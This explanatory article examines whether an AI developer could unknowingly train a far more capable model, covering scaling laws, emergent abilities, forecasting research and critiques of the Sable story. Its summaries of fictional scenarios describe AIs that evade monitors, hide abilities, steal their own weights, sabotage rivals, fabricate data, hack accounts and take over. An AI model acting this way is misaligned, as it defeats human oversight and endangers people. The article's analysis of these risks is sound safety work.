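# Accidentally Building an AI Far More Powerful Than Intended

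## What the scenario claims and the story most often used to tell it

"Dangerous general intelligence" is a loose label for a hypothetical accident in which a company trains what it takes to be its next ordinary artificial intelligence (AI) model, gets one that is far more capable, and does not realise this until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe. No single author seems to have coined the label. An article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses similar wording and predicts that general AI will threaten human survival even if runaway self-improvement turns out to be impossible. The best-known telling of the accident is the story of Sable, a fictional AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

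The idea rests on the fact that developers of modern AI find out what a new model can do by testing it after it is built, rather than deciding in advance.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text a user types in. The procedure gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Everything the model can eventually do comes from adjusting the weights.

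Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and computer code, and at every position the model predicts the next token. Its error, known as the loss, is the average of −log p over all these predictions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one chance in a hundred. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each weight w would affect the loss L, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The new value is w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Tens of thousands of specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) repeat this for weeks or months.

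Reinforcement learning usually follows. The developer gives the model tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a broken program, and a person, another model or a piece of software grades each attempt. The developer then adjusts the weights further to make the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in its high-scoring attempts. In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a deliberately simplified account of this process as trial and error, at the end of which "nobody really knows anything about how or why it's good at the task".

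A training run is one continuous stretch of such adjustment, lasting from hours to months. The computers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which staff can load and test while the run continues. The heavier testing, which tends to come after the run, includes large sets of questions with known answers, long tasks in which the model uses software tools, and open-ended attempts by specialists to find out whether the model could do things like carry out a cyberattack. Results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's abilities, so a hurried test can miss some of them. The company's own staff are often already using the model while this testing goes on. They can start well before the public release, and some models are never released outside the company.

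Developers never write down a list of skills for the model to have. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes their description of AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Developers can forecast the model's loss fairly well, because it falls along smooth curves, known as scaling laws, as they add data and computing power. But the loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so developers cannot tell from a small fall which chemistry problems the model can now solve or which hacking tasks it can now carry out. They therefore still have to measure its capability (what it can do when someone uses it well, as distinct from what it tends to do). Three researchers from OpenAI, Berkeley and Oxford, whose work The Decoder reported, thought that the abilities of AI systems were advancing much faster than anybody's understanding of how they work,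 and that a vastly superior AI might emerge unexpectedly as a result.

### Four links, all of which must hold

AI companies normally don't know everything their models can do, and this has not ended the world. It could only do so if four things were true of the same model.

1. There is a capability leap, a gain far above what earlier progress would have led the developer to expect from that step.
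2. The developer fails to notice in time. "In time" means before the model has had the opportunity to do something irreversible, which could be during training, in testing, in internal use or after release.
3. The model is misaligned. It has aims or habits of action that its developers did not intend and would not approve, and these are of a kind that leads to serious harm.
4. The model gains a decisive advantage, enough power to get its way against all the opposition that people and other AI systems can muster.

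If any one of these conditions fails, the outcome is different. Without a leap, AI progress continues as usual, with its usual risks. A developer that notices the leap can stop using the model and secure the weights. A far more capable model with acceptable aims would be a great benefit, though dangerous in the wrong hands. A hostile model that people can still overpower causes an incident, perhaps a terrible one, but the world recovers.

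The probability of the scenario is P(leap) × P(unnoticed, given a leap) × P(harmful aims, given an unnoticed leap) × P(decisive advantage, given all of that). The later terms are conditional because the links are not independent. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, writes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that one party arguably needs a large discontinuity to gain a decisive advantage. A model that is only slightly ahead of its rivals faces defenders with nearly equal tools. So the more likely someone thinks large leaps are, the higher their estimate for a decisive advantage should be.

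Building superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) by accident is different from building it on purpose. A company that succeeds in building it on purpose may kill just as many people, but it knows what it is attempting and can choose when to run the decisive experiment. The boundary is blurry in practice because the leading companies do aim at general ability. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, companies want "AI employees" who can act independently in every capacity that human employees can. The timing and size of the step would be accidental. The company wanted such a system eventually and had planned its safeguards for that later date.

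In a slow loss of control, by contrast, people hand more and more work to systems they can see are powerful, until they can no longer take it back. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) that a sudden arrival of powerful AI would give little warning, while a gradual one would leave time to test systems slightly below human level and involve governments. The outcome of a gradual arrival would then depend on political and economic competition that nobody steers.

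### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

"Suddenly" has two meanings in these debates, and mixing them causes much confusion. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), by Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly the full range of human mental work. Sudden emergence is the hypothesis that an extremely capable system abruptly follows weak ones. Explosive aftermath is the hypothesis that progress becomes extremely fast once AGI exists, however gradually it arrived. Issawiki's entry *Sudden emergence* describes these as a discontinuity to AGI and a discontinuity from it. The companion entry, *Explosive aftermath*, explains that two terms are needed because people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which they mean.

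Either can happen without the other. General AI might arrive after decades of visible, incremental gains and then improve itself rapidly. Or a single training run might produce a surprisingly capable model that no one, including the model itself, can improve further for years.

Garfinkel's doubts concerned emergence in particular. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that the classic presentations of AI risk seem to take for granted a "brain in the box" scenario, a term he borrowed from Yudkowsky. For some time there are only narrow AI systems with little effect on the world. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as smart as a person in most respects. In some versions, such as the one discussed in *Foom and Doom 1*, the box is in a basement, meaning that a small team could build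 it. Garfinkel offered other paths. In "smooth expansion", the share of tasks that AI can do and the breadth of individual systems both grow year by year, so the first system able to do everything a person can do is already far better than people at most of it. In another, which he credited to his colleague Eric Drexler, specialised systems do most tasks and very general ones never play a large role. He thought some messier mixture, hard to describe in advance, was maybe the most likely.

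The difference affects whether a developer could be taken by surprise. Garfinkel said a brain in a box would be as hard to predict as the date of a new mathematical proof, whereas the speed of computers is easy to extrapolate, and nobody expects them to become 10,000 times faster overnight. Gradual progress also brings small failures before large ones, so people learn which safety problems are real while the stakes are low.

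Gradual progress can still be fast, though. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* cites the researcher Paul Christiano's view that "merely very powerful" AI, enough for 50% economic growth, will come before AI powerful enough for 100%, probably by years. The essay adds that progress is continuous as long as it contains no jumps, even if it happens quickly. A developer that tests its models every few months could therefore be badly surprised by smooth but rapid progress.

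The accident scenario therefore requires something weaker than Garfinkel's sudden emergence. It requires only a jump relative to what the developer expected from one step, with no explosive aftermath. His picture of systems that are inconsequential right up to the jump is also out of date. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from 80,000 Hours, lists sources on AI agents that serve both good and bad ends, including Anthropic's account of the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Any leap would now start from systems that already matter. Developers have more experience of things going wrong, but a smaller leap would now take them beyond what they can handle.

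### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Soares is its president. Sable's story takes up the second of their book's three parts. Even critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that the book comes "closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom", so the story is worth examining closely.

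In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model named Sable. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists three differences between Sable and earlier AI: it has a humanlike long-term memory, it performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, and it reasons in vectors rather than words. Each vector is a list of 16,384 numbers, whereas the models of 2025 mostly worked through problems by writing text to themselves. A vector can hold vastly more information than a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, which carries at most about 17 bits, though nobody knows how much of that capacity a model could use. People cannot read Sable's vectors. In a passage that a commenter copied out under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Galvanic accepts this because a company that refused such a discovery would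 fall behind its competitors, and because other AI systems can imperfectly translate a little of the reasoning back into words.

The leap comes from the training method. The parallel scaling techniques are new, and nobody knows what Sable will be able to do when training ends. To find out, Galvanic sets it to work overnight on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when the book appeared. Galvanic gives Sable 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours. Collier put the largest real training runs of 2025 at tens of thousands of GPUs.

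Yudkowsky and Soares describe that night's thinking with four figures, which are quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the video retelling*: a hundred vectors a second, 200,000 GPUs, sixteen hours, and "over 1 trillion vectors total". The total is right if each GPU produces a hundred vectors a second, since sixteen hours are 57,600 seconds and 100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1.152 trillion. If a hundred a second were the rate for all the GPUs together, the total would be only 5.76 million. The book adds that if a vector were worth one English word, a human thinking 200 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, would need fourteen thousand years to think as much. Such a person would get through 192,000 words a day, or about 70 million a year. Fourteen thousand years is therefore about right for one trillion words but slightly low for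 1.152 trillion, which would take about 16,400 years.

The number is harder to interpret. Each GPU's share of the night is 5.76 million vectors, or thirty days of human thought if each vector counts as one word. Two hundred thousand people who each think for a month are not equivalent to one person who thinks for 16,400 years, because the one person's later thoughts can build on all the earlier ones. Parallel scaling matters so much to the plot because it addresses this difference. The story compares the AI to 200,000 brains that share memories and learning, rather than 200,000 people who talk to each other. Without that feature, the overnight run would be like a very large research institute working for a month, which is impressive but much less alien.

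Galvanic does not realize how powerful Sable is. It has trained Sable not to escape, using half a dozen techniques that worked on earlier models, and it has systems that watch for dangerous reasoning, but these safeguards fail during the night. In the morning the engineers find several modest theorems but no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Sable has held back the result that would have drawn attention. They are pleased, train the model further on the night's work, and release it to corporate customers within days.

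Nobody at Galvanic gave Sable harmful aims. It was trained on games, challenges involving deception and difficult problems, and it tended to succeed when it sought knowledge and used resources well. These tendencies persist when Sable becomes able to act on them more widely, and they easily lead it to see Galvanic's restrictions as obstacles. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, on the book's website, presents the plot as an illustration of how AI is liable to have weird and unintended preferences. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, on the same site, argues more generally that drives that produce good behaviour in training may settle into a different pattern once the AI is smarter or has more control over its surroundings, much as people now eat diets that evolution never prepared them for.

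Sable takes much longer to gain a decisive advantage. Copies of it on customers' networks begin to coordinate, steal the weights from Galvanic and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs. The copies spend months gathering money and influence and sabotaging rival AI projects. An engineered pandemic then breaks out, and within six months it has killed a tenth of humanity and left the survivors dependent on AI labour. Sable does not understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself until three years after leaving the laboratory, and it then becomes a superintelligence very quickly.

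In Garfinkel's terms, the story begins with something close to sudden emergence and puts the explosive aftermath at the end, when people have already lost. Sable considers improving itself early on but, as a commenter on the LessWrong posting of *More Was Possible* noted, decides that it cannot do so yet because it has no way to ensure that an improved version would share its aims. People disagree about how believable the opening leap is. Collier calls it a radical discontinuity, while a defender of the book sees three advances that are each already plausible.

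### What the authors say the story is for

Yudkowsky and Soares stand by the outcome of the Sable story because they think many paths lead to it, but they do not present the story itself as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they write that each choice in such a story may look plausible by itself, but that after a few choices the exact path is very unlikely. The book's coda makes the same point with the example of playing chess against the program Stockfish, where a human player cannot predict its moves but can safely predict the result.

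That defence works better for the question of whether humanity would survive a hostile superintelligence, where the details of how one came about may not matter much, than for the question of whether a company could build one without realising. The answer to the second question depends on the path, and a story whose authors grant that its path is improbable can show how the steps might fit together but not that they are likely to.

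The story also moves more slowly than its authors thought necessary, so that readers could follow it. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have gone almost straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. It considers this faster course entirely plausible and compares it to the morning in August 1945 when the world learned that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan.

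*Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that the story makes its AI company, Galvanic, fairly cautious so that readers won't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. It adds that the most reckless real companies will probably be worse. Yet *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity at large, one of the weakest points in the story, and says that a company paranoid enough to act on the warning signs would have shut Sable down. It defends the depiction by arguing that real companies already scale up models that show such signs, without knowing where the critical thresholds lie.

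Sable is therefore only partly an accident. Galvanic goes ahead knowing that its method is new and its results unpredictable. The engineers don't know how far the model has come, but they know it might be more powerful than they intended, and their apparent failure to notice is partly a decision to carry on.

The story reached more people through a video of about forty minutes by AI in Context. 80,000 Hours hosts the video's companion page. The video changes a good deal of the story, partly to keep it simple and partly to make Sable more like existing systems.

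| Feature | In the book | In the video |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Humanlike and long-term | Left out |
| Running on many GPUs | One mind that improves with more machines | Many separate copies |
| Reasoning | Vectors of numbers | Tokens, as in current language models |
| Its own later training | Sable influences it indirectly | Sable retrains itself |
| Riemann hypothesis | Sable could prove it and holds back | Left out |
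| Other versions of Sable | A smaller public model and specialised ones | Left out |

AI in Context say that none of this is a criticism of the book's realism. They argue that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to produce a dangerous model, so it might not require any major change in how developers build AI. In the book, however, the untried method and the shared mind explain why nobody could have predicted Sable's abilities. A scaled-up language model that runs as many separate copies is much closer to what developers have tested before, so the video needs another reason for the model's developers to be surprised. 80,000 Hours offer a loose precedent in their sources on the story's realism, where they list the results of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on a set of puzzles as an example of huge progress from a single run.

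### A slower story and a faster one

Karnofsky's story of how we could stumble into AI catastrophe involves no sudden leap in capability. It begins with customer service systems that give false information and sometimes insult people. Their makers train them to stop, which works as far as anyone can tell. Years later, AI systems do much of the work of scientific research, and the problems are more serious. Some systems fabricate data to make their new algorithms look good, and others, told to make money, break into bank accounts. Companies again train against each kind of misbehaviour, and the number of known incidents falls sharply.

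Karnofsky then imagines an argument at one of these companies. One person points to the chart of falling incidents and projects that a big enough model should never have one. A colleague replies that the models may only have become more patient and better at avoiding detection. Incidents would fall in either case, so the chart can't show who is right. Everyone in the story knows roughly how capable the systems are but misjudges their aims. Karnofsky says the details are very unlikely to match the future, but the basic picture is his default expectation for a world that pays little attention to the problem. His story assumes less than the Sable story does, because it can happen even if progress is gradual and companies notice every warning but respond with superficial fixes.

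In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a researcher starts a large training run and goes out drinking in San Francisco, expecting it to finish before he is due at the office the next afternoon. The run is routine, with data and tasks deliberately varied to bring out new abilities in a single model. The narrator justifies the haste by pointing to AlphaZero, the DeepMind game-playing program that went from nothing to superhuman Go in less than a day. Nobody could do research if training a model took eighteen years, as raising a child does, the narrator remarks, so researchers use enough computing power to fit years of learning into days. The story ends, as its title suggests, with the AI taking over the world. Galvanic had people waiting for the results in the morning, whereas the entire run in Branwen's story can take place while the researcher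 is out.

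## Whether abilities can appear abruptly during training

An accident like Galvanic's requires a training run whose result surprises its developers. Developers can forecast a model's loss before paying for the full run, but they are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do at that loss.

### What scaling laws predict

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss follows a power law. In their data it was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation that goes into training, so every tenfold increase in computation multiplied the loss by about 0.89. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law in 2022 by separating the two things that computation pays for, a larger model and more text. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training text, their fit was

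L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. Because loss is an average of −log p, a loss of L means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens is e^−L. The hundredfold increase in computation therefore raises that mean from 14.4% to 16.3%.

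A developer can rely on that small improvement, but can't easily tell from the two percentages whether the larger model will be able to find a flaw in a web browser. OpenAI had this difficulty with GPT-4. The GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) describes how staff predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. They also predicted how many of a set of short programming problems it would solve. Other abilities remained hard to predict. One test measures whether a model can recognise a bad bet that happened to pay off. Among earlier models, larger ones had scored worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

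### Emergent abilities and the scoring critique

Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, meaning that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. In arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size up.

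A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they looked at in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When they scored the arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement appeared gradual rather than sudden.

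Suppose an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^10. For a task with a hundred parts, the probability falls to p^100.

| Accuracy on each part | All 10 parts right | All 100 parts right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
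| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

As a model's accuracy on each part of the ten-part task rises from 80% to 99%, someone who scores only complete answers sees the same model go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

The critique helps developers to the extent that they can identify the steps in a task. A company that knows its model gets 90% of the steps right can work out in advance how often the model will complete the whole task at 99%. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters outside the laboratory. A burglar who opens nine of a vault's ten locks gets nothing, and the same is true of someone who completes most of the steps in breaking into a computer network or building a weapon. The outcome can therefore change abruptly even when accuracy on each step improves smoothly.

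The parts of a task are also often unclear. Researchers who rescore an arithmetic test know what a nearly correct sum looks like, but it is harder to say what a nearly successful deception looks like, or how to average it with others. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never repairs them. A model that learns to check its own work can improve much faster on long tasks than its accuracy on single steps would suggest, and researchers would have to think of measuring its ability to check.

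Some researchers doubted that the jumps were artefacts. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites later experiments in which sharp jumps persisted under continuous scoring. It also describes research suggesting that a model's loss predicts its abilities better than its size does. On this view, a model performs a difficult task no better than chance until its loss has fallen far enough, and then it starts to improve. A developer could use this to predict when a new model will acquire an ability that some earlier model already has. This is less useful for predicting abilities that no model has had yet, because nobody knows what loss they require.

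### Jumps inside a single run

Wei and Schaeffer mostly compared finished models of different sizes. The accident scenario involves a single model changing as it trains, and at least one abrupt jump during training is well established.

It involves a mechanism called an induction head. If a passage mentions Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" turns up again later, an induction head lets the model guess that "Lovelace" comes next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. An induction head needs two components that work together. One, in an early layer, records at each token which token came before it. The other, in a later layer, looks for a token whose record matches the current token and copies the token it finds.

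In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, and every one with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They measured how much better each model predicted text when it had seen more of the passage. According to Kendiukhov, this advantage was below 0.15 nats (units of loss calculated with natural logarithms) before the heads formed and about 0.4 nats afterward. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability it would have given it with less of the passage. Nats are a continuous measure, so Schaeffer's objection doesn't apply.

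Training can therefore produce a new and quite general skill all at once. This example is less alarming because of its timing. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so the jump comes in the first fraction of a percent of the run, when the model is still useless. It also happens in every model, so a developer who has trained one can expect it in the next. Nobody has shown that dangerous abilities appear this abruptly late in a run.

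Even if abilities appear abruptly, there may be some warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small language models and tried to predict when each would acquire induction. Thirty two-layer models, differing only in their random starting weights, learned an artificial language. The ability appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400. Its early-layer component always formed first, and the order in which the models formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired the full ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). This typically gave 975 steps of warning, or about 15% of the training. Falling loss ranked the models just as well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so a developer watching the loss would have learned of the ability at about the time it appeared.

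Howe then tried to break the method, and partly succeeded. The alarm had stayed silent in fifteen control runs where induction was impossible, either because the text had no repetition or because the model had only one layer. But in a new artificial language where the early component was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten runs in which the ability could not form. Combining it with a sign from the model's behaviour solved that problem. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability, so Howe replaced the fixed figure of 975 steps with a ratio. The ability arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off, so after an alarm at step 5,000 it is expected at roughly step 5,950. In a fresh test at another learning rate, all five models fell within the range that Howe had fixed beforehand.

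An earlier part of the project, which used 466 training runs, had worse results. It studied grokking, a laboratory phenomenon in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, becomes able to solve new ones. A confirmation test showed that one signal, which had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, was mostly detecting the experimenter's changes to the training. Alarm levels tuned on one type of task did not carry over to another. The forecaster that best avoided false alarms in ordinary runs did worst when the training method changed. This is a serious weakness because a developer would most want a warning when using a new training method.

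The whole project ran on one consumer graphics card, and frontier models differ from the models it studied in more than size. Researchers have spent years studying how induction heads work, but nobody knows which component forms shortly before a model becomes able to write a working cyberattack. A company also trains one frontier model at a time, without thirty near-identical copies to learn from or a set of runs in which the ability cannot form. Howe acknowledges these gaps. The method also requires someone to name the ability in advance, and in the accident scenario the developer may never have thought of it.

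### Steady progress and sudden thresholds

Some defenders of the Sable story think it is a mistake to focus on jumps in ability. They argue that people care about whether an AI can outwit them, not how it scores on a scale of intelligence, and that this can change quickly even while the score rises slowly. If a model gained one IQ point a day, it would still go from outwitting people occasionally to outwitting them reliably in a fairly short time.

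Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, has given two historical examples of steady progress having abrupt effects. Engines improved steadily for two centuries, and for most of that time horses were unaffected, but between 1930 and 1950 about 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

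AI coding is a more recent example. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was somewhat useful to programmers. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 had changed how many of them worked, although it was one more in a series of improved models, with no obvious break in method. On this argument, AI could improve at hacking, persuasion, virus design and AI research in the same way. These abilities all depend on general intelligence, and none has to be far beyond the best humans to be dangerous, so they might all become dangerous at about the same time. If one lags, the others will be even stronger by the time it catches up. A developer could then add the last missing ability without realising that the rest were already in place.

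Chess is a good place to test this, because its rating system has a formula for it. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. To have an expected score of 10%, a player must be about 382 points weaker, and for 90% about 382 points stronger. Going from one to the other takes about 763 points. At 50 points a year that is a little over fifteen years, so Jones's figures don't quite fit together. Ten years would have given the computers 500 points, enough to go from 10% to about 66%. Either the programs were improving by more like 76 points a year during that decade, or the reversal took longer than he says.

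The formula also limits how abrupt a threshold effect can be. The expected score rises fastest when the players are equal, and even then an extra 50 rating points only raises it from 50% to 57%. A developer who tested such a system every three months would never see its expected score change by more than two percentage points between tests.

Taking over a company's servers may be more like winning ten games in a row than winning one. Requiring ten straight wins combines the threshold with the all-or-nothing score, which makes the change sharper, but less than one might expect. Ignoring draws, the chance of ten straight wins rises from 10% to 90% over about 555 rating points, or eleven years at the same pace.

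So thresholds can make steady progress feel sudden to a grandmaster looking back over a career, or to a programmer looking back over nine months. But the change would happen overnight only if a single training run covered most of the threshold. This is more likely when the steps between models are large compared with the width of the threshold, and AI could improve faster than chess programs did.

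The argument is stronger if it rests on not knowing where the threshold is. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that knowing a benchmark will stay on trend for a few years doesn't help much if nobody knows where on the curve the practical abilities appear. A chess player can look up an opponent's rating, but nobody has a rating for the security of the world's computer networks or for how hard it is to deceive a company's board. A model with entirely predictable benchmark scores could still be the one that breaches those networks or deceives a board.

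### How well people have forecast new abilities

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI performance on several tests. One was MATH, a set of high school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%.

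Google built Minerva, the model that got 50.3%, by combining several methods that were each already known or close to it. It took an existing large language model, trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The forecasters had apparently not considered what effect the methods would have together on problems where one mistake makes the answer wrong. They were also outsiders, whereas Google's researchers could test smaller versions as they went along and were presumably less surprised.

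Experts on the pace of AI have made similar mistakes. Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave it less than an 8% chance, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano lost the bet. Bensinger recalls that Christiano had put the probability of a very fast takeoff at 30% in 2018 and said in 2022 that losing might move him to 50%. A single result is weak evidence about sudden leaps, since both men were thinking in terms of years, but it is a reason to be less confident in smooth extrapolation.

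*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that unpredictability makes every other AI risk worse, because abilities often arrive before the safety measures for them. Forecasts sometimes overestimate abilities too, and people remember the dramatic errors. Still, a developer preparing for an AI more powerful than intended should care more about the underestimates.

Attempts to forecast when abilities will appear have had mixed results. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training small models specifically on a task made the ability appear earlier than it otherwise would. They could sometimes use this to predict its appearance in models trained with up to four times the computation, which is useful, though a fourfold increase is modest by the standards of frontier training. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and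 Kyunghyun Cho reexamined published data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. It adds that tests before release don't reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The evidence doesn't support much more than this. Developers can expect to be wrong about some abilities, occasionally by a lot. In the cases on record, though, tests revealed the unexpected ability, as Google's published score did on the MATH benchmark.

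### The dispute over Sable's extra run

Since 2025, much of the argument about sudden leaps has been about one night in a fictional scenario, when a company called Galvanic runs its AI, Sable, on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. A large training run in 2025 probably used something like 50,000 GPUs for ninety days, or 108 million GPU-hours. The night would therefore add about 3% to the computation already used to train the model. If Galvanic used it for more of the same training, Kaplan's law implies that the loss would fall by about 0.15%.

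Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, made a similar objection in the discussion of his *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He accepts that models can behave differently at larger scale and that developers must keep measuring them. But he takes a change of scale to mean a completely new training run, and he sees Sable's night as only a "cherry on top" of a run that has already finished. He doesn't believe that a method for keeping a model aligned would work one day and fail completely after sixteen more hours.

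Barak's objection is mostly about Sable's aims. He thinks one more step of training won't suddenly give a model bad aims, unless it damages the model so badly that everyone notices. He also expects abilities to grow gradually. He cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. According to its measurements, the length of the tasks agents can complete roughly quadruples each year. At that rate, going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month takes a little over two years. He argues that there would be a noticeable gap between an AI that matches a top hacker, one that matches a top team and one that matches a leading state, and that defenders would have AI too.

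A commenter replied that many methods that work at small scale stop working at larger scale. Models often look well behaved when developers train them lightly towards a goal, then start exploiting loopholes when the training is more intense. This is a fair point about scale, but it doesn't fully answer Barak, who agrees that things can get worse with more training and thinks developers would see it happening.

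Clara Collier accepts that AI progress has been fast, but points out that it has left plenty of time between the intelligence of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein, a gap Yudkowsky once expected AI to cross almost instantly. In her comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by Max Harms of MIRI to her review, she says that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares face a dilemma. If Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models, studying those models should have taught Galvanic something about how to contain it. If Sable is too different for those lessons to help, the story contains the kind of discontinuity that they say they don't need.

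The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely". *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a LessWrong post that collects reviewers' objections to the book, quotes him on this. He allows that AI could go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years, but he argues that there would still be a series of intermediate models, and that people could use each one to help align or control the next. He thinks this period is the crucial one and that the book skips it.

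Bensinger answers that the leap is a normal size. Yudkowsky and Soares based Sable's night on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They were writing that part of the book just after o3 produced its results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Bensinger says the field regularly takes steps that large, and that from a distance they add up to a fairly smooth curve. He suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was a good guess for the next ARC-AGI.

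The ARC Prize Foundation reports that GPT-4o scored 5% on its test in 2024 and that o3 scored 75.7% that December. If each puzzle is treated as a chess opponent, the gain is about 709 rating points, nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 90%. So the improvement from one AI model to another can be large enough to cross a threshold in one step, at least on one test.

The o3 result is weaker support for what happens to Sable. OpenAI had trained o3 with much more reinforcement learning than its predecessors, and had included many of ARC-AGI's public practice puzzles in the training. When the finished model was given 172 times as much computation to think with, its score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%, but most of its gain over earlier models was already present without the extra computation. OpenAI also knew about the gain, because the model was being tested and nobody had reason to suspect it of hiding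 its ability.

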